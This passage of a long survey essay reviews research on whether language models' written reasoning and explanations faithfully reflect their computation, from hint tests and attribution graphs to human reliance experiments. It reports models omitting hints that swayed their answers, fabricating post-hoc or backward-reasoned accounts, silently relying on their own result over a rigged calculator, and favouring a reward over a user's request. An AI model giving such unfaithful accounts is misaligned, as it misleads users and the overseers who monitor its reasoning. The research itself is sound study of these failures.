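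Newer tests give higher figures, though the increase doesn't reflect a clear improvement in the models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

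DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

The scores depend heavily on how the responses are judged. Young also scored the same responses by first searching for phrases such as "professor said" and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of models. This raised the overall score to 82.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with this method (98.9%) but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge (68.3%). Sonnet had instructions to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is a stricter test than checking whether the reasoning mentioned it.

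How often models mentioned the hint also depended on its supposed source. They mentioned it in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. This is a problem for ordinary users, who are much more likely to give a chatbot the second and third kinds of hint than the first.

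Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports that 11 models mentioned a hint in only 20.7% of trials. This figure is not comparable with Young's, because it includes trials where the hint did not change the answer. Mehta's more useful result concerns prompts. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but the models also seemed to report hints in 68.2% of the control questions, which contained none. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. (Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a truthful "I notice no hints" may have counted as a false report.)

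When Mehta asked afterwards whether there had been a hint, the models said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them. These answers are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the question suggests the answer and the models could still find the hint in their context.

### Whether hint tests are too harsh

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports hint tests on three small models. At least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava object to calling all of this reasoning unfaithful, because a chain of thought reduces a computation spread across a whole network to a few sentences. It has to leave things out, and what it does include may still be accurate.

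They first replaced each of these chains with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, and in one, 60%. The reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it omitted the hint.

They then sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the hint. With the professor hint and 16 responses, this chance was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. They argue that the rise with $k$ is evidence of incomplete reporting rather than occasional honesty. But anything that happens occasionally is more likely to happen at least once when there are more tries. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its responses would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. A user normally sees one response, so the single-response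 figure is the relevant one. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, sampling more responses barely raised the chance of a mention for these models.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given a prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$. Adding the hint turns the prompt into $x_h$, and the model then writes different reasoning, $c_h$. The direct and indirect effects are averages, over many questions, of

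$$p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \quad \text{and} \quad p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and reasoning. If adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If combining the original prompt with the reasoning the model wrote with the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three models on every task, so the written reasoning carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

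This shows that a chain of thought can fail a hint test and still help produce the answer. That is much less reassuring for someone who has to rely on the stated reasons. A hint that reverses the answer is surely a critical factor, so omitting it fails the completeness requirement even on a generous reading. The rejected applicant in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment would be no better off if the model's argument about debt had helped to produce the rejection.

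### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests of this kind. In the truncation test, the researchers cut the chain of thought off after 20% of its length, then 40% and so on, and make the model answer immediately each time. If the model already answers correctly after the first 20%, it probably did not need the rest. In the second test, they insert a mistake at each of these points and let the model continue. If it still reaches the right answer, it may not be relying on what it has written.

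Both tests give a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the answer depends more on the written reasoning. Across four sets of reasoning problems, the open model Qwen3-14B scored 0.28 to 0.58 for truncation and 0.62 to 0.79 for inserted mistakes.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that truncating the reasoning tests whether a model needs it, while inserting errors tests whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next. The results can differ, since a model may be able to do an easy sum without any written steps but still copy a wrong number when the steps contain one. How much the written steps matter depends on the difficulty of the task, as the paper's title indicates.

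Tests that insert mistakes into the reasoning are hard to interpret. A model that notices the mistake and openly corrects it will keep its answer, even though it clearly used the text. If the answer changes, the strange sentence may have disrupted the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) addresses disruption by making changes that should lead to a known new answer. In the triangle problem, for example, changing the hypotenuse from 13 to 14 should lead a model that uses this step to answer 31. If it answers 27, the change affected it, but not in the way the written reasoning implies.

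None of these tests reliably detects a shortcut that a model takes while writing out coherent reasoning. To find one, researchers have to look inside the model, where they have sometimes seen a computation that contradicts the written steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that surface agreement alone cannot establish faithfulness.

### Measuring how much one step matters

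Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step without damaging the text. They let the model continue many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches the final answer it originally gave. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the step, the step's advantage is

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s),$$

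where $V$ is the chance of reaching that answer from before the step and $Q$ the chance from after it.

In one geometry problem, a model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and went on to check. This did not change its chance of reaching its final, correct answer. Much later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and found a wrong sign. Before this step, about 26 of 50 continuations reached the answer, so $V = 0.52$. After it, about 47 of 50 did, so $Q = 0.94$. The step's advantage is $0.94 - 0.52 = 0.42$.

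With 50 continuations on each side, the standard error of this difference is about 0.08, so the true advantage probably lies between 0.27 and 0.57. A chain of thought can have hundreds of steps, and some would look important by chance. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting jumps, and call a step consequential only if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the probability by more than 0.1. Only 1.8% of the steps were consequential in the main test, which used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with its long reasoning mode switched off. Consequential steps were more common on hard problems than on easy ones, and nearly every response to a hard problem had at least one.

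An earlier measure by Bogdan and colleagues compares the whole spread of possible answers before and after a step, so it also picks up shifts between two irrelevant wrong answers. It doesn't show whether the step moved the model towards or away from its final answer.

A step can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero, because advantage measures how much the step changes the model's chance of success. If the model works out the hypotenuse correctly in all 50 continuations, writing "13" does not change that chance, even though the answer depends on the number.

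Du and colleagues found that with the long reasoning mode on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it starts writing. But every continuation includes written reasoning, so the result shows that the model now reaches the answer reliably when it can write out its reasoning. It might still fail if it had to answer straight away.

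Du and colleagues also measured how a hint affects the reasoning. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal stories whose writers most readers had judged to be in the wrong, with and without a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. The hint raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95% and lowered the share of responses containing a consequential step from 58% to 15%. The hint had mostly determined the answer before the reasoning began. A response that mentioned the hint would pass the usual test even if none of its reasoning affected the answer.

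### Finding the important steps by reading

The two self-checking steps in the geometry problem look about equally important on the page. To test whether the text reveals the difference, Du and colleagues asked language models to read whole responses and rate every step. Larger judges did better than chance, but on the main test even the best one scored nine times below the ceiling. (The ceiling is less than perfect because the correct labels are themselves estimates from a limited number of continuations.)

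They then trained models for this task. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In responses that ended in a correct answer, only 8–16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. A random choice would be right about 2% of the time. On a set of problems the models had not seen, 18–29% of the top-ranked steps in correct responses were consequential, still well below the ceiling of 56%.

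The consequential step may be easier to find in wrong answers because it is often the one that states the answer. In a correct response, it is often the step where the model finds how to solve the problem, which can look much like the failed attempts around it. The readers in this test were all language models, so people might do better or worse. But an employee who cites the "key step" of a model's reasoning to justify a decision has little basis for choosing that step without a test like this one.

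### Training for clearer or more faithful reasoning

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained models to write reasoning that other models can follow. Their method, REMUL, cuts a chain of thought off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three "listener" models continue the reasoning from each cut without seeing the original answer. The original model earns one point each time a listener reaches the same answer, up to nine points. This reward lowered accuracy, so they added a separate round of training on correct answers, which ignores the reasoning text.

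The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over the four sets of problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Mentions the hint | Truncation score | Inserted-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Rewards for mentioning hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Rewards from listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
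| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

REMUL slightly improved the results in every column. The reasoning was also usually a little shorter, and another model rated it slightly more legible.

Rewarding the model for mentioning hints raised its hint score by more than 12 points but made its other scores worse. Zaman and Srivastava had warned that developers might train for this test in ways that reduce faithfulness. A high hint score alone is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, especially if the developer trained the model on similar hints.

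REMUL is limited because a listener can follow a clear argument to the model's answer even if that argument played no part in the model's decision. If a model rejects a loan because of an irrelevant sentence but writes a persuasive paragraph about debt, the listeners will probably reject the loan too. Sivakumaran and colleagues' other tests suggest that the training did more than make the reasoning persuasive, but the gains are too small to rule out merely persuasive reasoning in any one case.

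Developers disagree about whether to reward the reasoning text. OpenAI aims not to grade it during reinforcement learning, because it expects that enough such pressure would make the text less useful for monitoring. It discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, but found no clear damage when it analyzed them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), by contrast, proposes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor to grade it. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

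### What the user sees

Most of these tests examine the raw chain of thought. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it in full, but companies that offer closed models often show users only a summary or the answer.

Young searched the models' raw reasoning and final answers for words related to the hint. In cases where the hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it about 87.5% of the time on average, but the final answer did so only 28.6% of the time. The figures were 93% and 0% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and 95.5% and 72.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Many of the final answers were probably too short to include reasons, because the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for an explanation. This is a simpler account than Young's, which suggests that models systematically suppress the information. In either case, an employee who saves only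 the final answer is likely to lose the disclosure that the hint influenced it.

A summary of a model's reasoning can omit an influential factor that the raw text mentions. If the raw reasoning mentions such a factor 70% of the time, and the summary keeps 60% of those mentions, the user sees the factor in only 42% of cases. A test of the raw reasoning therefore doesn't show that the summary is reliable, so a provider that cites such a test should say whether its customers see the raw reasoning or a summary.

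Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining and some changes in model design to stronger reasoning without a chain of thought. It predicts that written reasoning will become harder to use for monitoring as models improve. The debate became public in September, when Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

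## Checking an explanation against the model's internal computation

A model's written reasoning can hide the shortcut the model used to reach an answer, so researchers have compared a few explanations with the internal computation that produced the answers.

### Features and attribution graphs

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that represent concepts, such as Texas or "a number ending in 6".

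Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found features by training a second network to imitate part of the first. At layer $\ell$, it turns the model's vector $x^{\ell}$ into feature activations $a^{\ell}$, and uses these to reconstruct the output $y^{\ell}$ of that layer's neurons:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

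Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction of one feature, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active on an average token. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

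An attribution graph traces one output back through the features to the prompt. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that connects them. The links into a feature add up to its total input. To make this sum exact, the method treats attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, as fixed. It also adds "error nodes" for whatever the features miss.

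In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph of the computation, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated those for California, and Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

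### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They then traced the computation that had produced 95 in the same conversation and found that the model had used a different method.

Haiku works along parallel routes. A rough route combines features for "near 36" and "near 60" into one for "the sum is near 92". An exact route handles only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate something like an entry in a memorised addition table, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (The graph also contains a route of intermediate precision.)

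Ameisen and colleagues tested these routes by reversing the activation of selected features. When they reversed "ends in 6", the last-digit route failed, the estimate of 92 was mostly unaffected, and Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph was therefore better at predicting which route would fail than at predicting the exact wrong answer.

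The same table entry is also active outside arithmetic problems. Haiku used it to date a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the correct year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku wrote 1998.

Haiku's account is partly right, since it did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. But it left out the rough estimate, and none of the routes the researchers found includes carrying a 1. Barez and colleagues class such accounts as incomplete rather than false, which seems generous, because Haiku described a specific step, carrying, that it apparently did not take. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process. Haiku gave its account after the answer, so this case does not show that reasoning written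 beforehand would be equally wrong.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning that Haiku wrote before answering. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote out steps in which it gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to reach 4.

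In the graph, the 0.8 came from the suggested 4 and the 5 that Haiku was about to multiply by, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at those answers instead. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

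A hint test could have shown that the suggestion determined the answer. The graph also shows where the suggestion entered the reasoning, so a reviewer would know that the model invented the line giving the cosine. However, the researchers chose an artificial problem and already had a good idea of what they would find. They also could not explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because their method does not trace the causes of attention.

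Internal evidence can also support a model's explanation. The researchers told Haiku about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Haiku answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct or gallbladder problem. So the diagnosis Haiku gave as its reason had helped cause its answer. This was a textbook case, though. In a less clear case, about a man with possible heart trouble, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether Haiku was comparing diagnoses.

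### Which words in the prompt mattered

Users often want something simpler than a graph, such as which words in the prompt led to the answer. A common method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a blank input $x_0$, moves in small steps to the real input $x$, and adds up how much each part of the input changes the output's score $f$ along the way:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_0 + \alpha (x - x_0))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

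Here $x_i$ is one number in a token's vector, and the token's score is the sum over all the numbers in that vector. In theory, the scores of all the tokens add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that such scores have no fixed meaning when applied to a language model, because the words the model has already written are both its output and part of its input. For example, a model might translate "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and the scores might be used to explain "noir". If every earlier word can receive credit, most goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict the next word. If those French words stay in the input but cannot receive credit, most goes to "black". Both results are correct answers to different questions.

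In May 2026 Nguyen measured how much this matters, using 120 short factual questions and OLMoE, a small open model. With every earlier token eligible, credit was divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| The developer's standing instructions | 10% |
| Formatting tokens that structure the chat | 36% |

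When Nguyen excluded the model's own words from the ranking, the order of the prompt tokens also changed, and about half of the top five were different.

Suppose a model summarises a company report and includes a figure that the report does not contain. An analyst finds that most of the credit for the figure goes to the preceding words of the summary, and concludes that the report did not contribute. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. To find which passage of the report contributed to the error, the analyst should hold the summary's earlier words fixed and assign credit only to the report. The analyst also has to choose which output to explain and how to score it. Switching from the model's raw score for a word to that word's probability again changed about half of the top five tokens.

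The percentages are also less exact than they look. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many specialised blocks, and the choice of blocks can change abruptly along the path from the blank input to the real one. Even with 200 steps along that path, the sum of the scores typically differed from the change in output it should equal by 47% of that change. Holding the choice of blocks fixed reduced the gap to 17%. The ranking was still informative, because in 91% of cases removing tokens in ranked order affected the output more than removing them at random. Nguyen used only one method and answers of at most 16 tokens. In longer answers, the model's own words would probably account for a larger share.

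### Steerling, a model built to be interpretable

Guide Labs, where Nguyen works, builds parts of the explanation into the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Just before Steerling chooses a word, it splits its internal vector into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

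The known part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of concepts with names. A labelling system called Atlas produced a library of more than 33,000 of these and marked where they occur in the training text. The unknown part, $\hat{u}$, is a weighted sum of concepts that Steerling learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score of a word $y$ is then

$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon,$$

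where $W_y$ is the word's own vector of weights. The split is exact because Steerling calculates the score from these three parts and nothing else.

One of Guide Labs' measures counts known and unknown concepts together, so a high figure does not mean that people can understand most of the output. Suppose a word scores 12, with 5 from known concepts, 6 from unknown ones and 1 from the remainder. The measure would be 92%, although only 42% of the score comes from concepts with names a person could read.

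The split also covers only the last step. The earlier layers, which determine how active each concept is, remain as hard to read as in other models. Madsen and colleagues also warn that a concept labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender. Human raters scored Atlas's labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by people 3.50. But they judged how well each label fitted a list of typical words, which does not show how the finished model uses the concept.

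Steerling's scores for words in the prompt also come from its own computation. Steerling was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so it has a learned representation of a missing token, which serves as the blank input for Integrated Gradients. OLMoE has no such representation, so Nguyen had to use zeros instead. The scores are still approximate, and for one version of Steerling, Nguyen found a gap of 13% after 2,048 steps.

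Steerling also lists training passages for each stretch of its output, using a similarity search. A different model had turned about 11 billion training passages into vectors. A small network converts Steerling's internal vector into the same format, and software returns the passages with the closest vectors. These passages are similar in meaning to the output, but the search does not show whether they influenced it. Madsen and colleagues say they did not attempt influence functions because the calculation was intractable at this scale.

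They argue that such a search is meaningful if the similarities reflect the model's own representations, which is guaranteed when the encoder that feeds the model's predictions also encodes the training passages. Their system lacks this guarantee because a different model encoded the passages. The search returned the right passage among its top ten in 96.8% of tests, but the queries were passages from the index itself. The figure therefore measures search accuracy, not whether the listed passages were connected to an output.

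On average, Steerling scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. A developer could therefore get exact concept scores with a modest loss in performance, at least for models of this size.

### Putting internal states into words

Features and graphs still need an expert to interpret them (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Models can sometimes name a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, but specially trained models describe activations much better.

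Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to work together. One copy receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where AR is the copy that rebuilds the vector. With the finished systems, the rebuilt vectors captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions must therefore contain much of the information in the vectors.

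But the training does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could have learned a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The vectors rebuilt from these altered descriptions were only slightly less accurate, which suggests that the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words.

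The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the original model's behaviour would change. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and a description of its state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The couplet then usually ended in "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

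In a more convincing experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the developer's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions did not specify an odd answer, but it increased the share of odd answers more than a random change to the model's activations did.

Other evidence sometimes confirmed what the descriptions suggested. The researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, but Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this account. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers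 to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

The descriptions also contain many false details, and further training did not reduce them. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text the model was reading, because nobody has an independent record of what its internal state represents. A manager should therefore not accept a single description as the reason for a decision unless someone has tested it in another way.

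### What the methods miss and what they cost

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among these successes. The graphs are built from an imitation of the model, which for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. On a smaller research model, an imitation running on its own chose the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts, although the test left out the easiest prompts. Changing a feature had similar effects in the original and the imitation one layer later, but the effects diverged over further layers.

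The features may also depend partly on chance. Madsen and colleagues, who offer a competing approach, cite research on sparse autoencoders, a closely related way of finding features. In that research, autoencoders trained with different random seeds found different features, and random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some tests. Two teams might therefore draw different graphs for the same answer, so experiments that change the real model's output, such as turning 95 into 98, are better evidence than the graph alone.

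Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, although testing that understanding can take longer. Anthropic puts the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, which are far shorter than the reasoning many models now produce.

All of this work except the analysis of finished graphs requires the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making graphs and a website for exploring them, but these tools work only with open-weight models. Someone refused a loan by a bank that uses a closed model would need the model's developer to run the analysis.

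A graph also loses detail as researchers make it readable. Ameisen and colleagues measured this loss for a prompt that asked a model to complete an acronym. Their measure, completeness, is roughly the share of the important inputs in the graph that come from features instead of errors or deleted nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
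| 27 | 0.58 |

Before publishing a graph, researchers group the remaining nodes by hand and draw only the parts they consider interesting. They did not measure how much of the computation these simplified diagrams capture. Summarizing a diagram in a sentence leaves out even more. For example, "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas, then named the capital" accurately describes part of what Haiku did, but the full graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". A reader of that sentence could wrongly conclude that Haiku relied entirely on working out the state.

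## Presenting sources and reasons so that people check them

Legibility depends on the reader, so researchers have to test it on people. Measuring whether readers accept right answers and reject wrong ones is more useful than asking them whether an explanation seems clear, because a clear explanation can persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. A reader who accepts every answer overrelies on the 20 wrong ones and never underrelies.

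A colleague opens the sources for all 100 answers. He corrects 15 of the wrong answers, but he also misreads four sources and so replaces four right answers with wrong ones. He finishes with 91 right answers, up from 80. He has overrelied on 5 of the 20 wrong answers (25%) and underrelied on 4 of the 80 right ones (5%). At a minute per check, he has spent about nine minutes for each extra right answer.

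If he had trusted the model less and rejected a random quarter of its answers, he would have thrown out about 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Even if half of his replacement guesses were right, he would have ended up with about 72 right answers, fewer than the reader who accepted everything. A design that only makes people warier can therefore make their decisions worse.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

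Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a prepared answer from a fictional model called Theta, whose answers were right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of supporting details, with three links, or with both. Kim and colleagues call the supporting details an explanation but do not assume that they describe how a model reached the answer.

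The table shows the share of participants' final answers that were correct. The last column projects this share for a model that is right 80% of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way.

| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Projected for an 80% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 66% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 65% |
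| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 69% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but people still accepted 68% of the wrong answers that came with links.

When Theta was wrong, participants were also more confident in their final answers if they had seen an explanation or links. Their average confidence was 5.47 out of 7 with an explanation and 5.43 with links, compared with 4.92 with nothing added. Their confidence was a poor guide to which design had helped, because explanations had made their answers worse and links had made them better.

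All the projected figures are below 80%, the score someone would get by accepting every answer. This is probably partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The best design also depends on how accurate the model is. In these data, links alone beat links with an explanation only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time.

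Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they didn't. Some of this difference may exist because careful people are more likely to open links. The linked pages were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which readers can't count on with a chatbot's citations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations could increase trust even when they gave weak support.

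Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers accidentally helped people by contradicting themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. With only three such questions, something else about them could explain part of the gap.

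### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld think explanations so often fail to improve decisions because, in most tasks, the answer is hard to verify whatever the explanation.

A simple calculation shows when checking saves time. Suppose that redoing a task takes $r$ minutes, checking the model's answer takes $c$ minutes, and the answer is wrong with probability $w$. Someone who checks every answer and redoes only the wrong ones spends $c + wr$ minutes on average. This is less than redoing everything if

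$$c < (1 - w)\,r.$$

If 20% of answers are wrong and redoing one takes ten minutes, checking every answer is faster than redoing every answer only if a check takes less than eight minutes. If the user would otherwise skip the check, and an uncorrected error would take up $L$ minutes of her time later, checking is worthwhile only if $c + wr < wL$, where $c$ is the time a check takes, $w$ is the share of answers that are wrong and $r$ is the time needed to redo one. For a two-minute check, that means an error has to take up more than 20 minutes. Both conditions assume that checks catch every error, so in practice checks need to be somewhat faster. Kim and colleagues paid all their participants the same $3.75, so a wrong answer cost them nothing, which may be one reason so few opened the links.

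The results on contradictions and links fit Fok and Weld's argument well. Anyone who noticed the two conflicting population figures could reject the answer about Brazil without leaving the page. When the explanation of a wrong answer was consistent, people had no such way to check it and relied on the answer more. Links made checking easier because people didn't have to search for the sources themselves.

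In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe an earlier experiment in which people predicted apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw the weight it gave to each apartment feature. People were best at guessing what the model would predict when it used just two features and they could see the weights. But people who saw the weights were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, probably because they had too much information to take in. The weights let them reproduce the model's calculation but were little help in judging whether the price was sensible.

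Fok and Weld's claim is too strong, because explanations can improve people's accuracy without helping them verify answers. When Theta was right, an explanation raised participants' accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2%, though few of them can have verified anything, since they had no links. If a model is right much more often than its user, anything that persuades her to accept its answers will improve her results on average. But persuasion alone can't raise her accuracy above the model's. For complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, she has to reject the model's wrong answers, so she needs some way to tell them from the right ones.

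Fok and Weld also distinguish two standards for judging reliance. Under the outcome-graded standard, accepting any wrong answer is a mistake. Under the strategy-graded standard, accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable if the user had good grounds to expect the model to do better than she would. The reader who accepts all 100 answers in the example makes 20 mistakes by the first standard and perhaps none by the second.

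### Less trust, same behaviour

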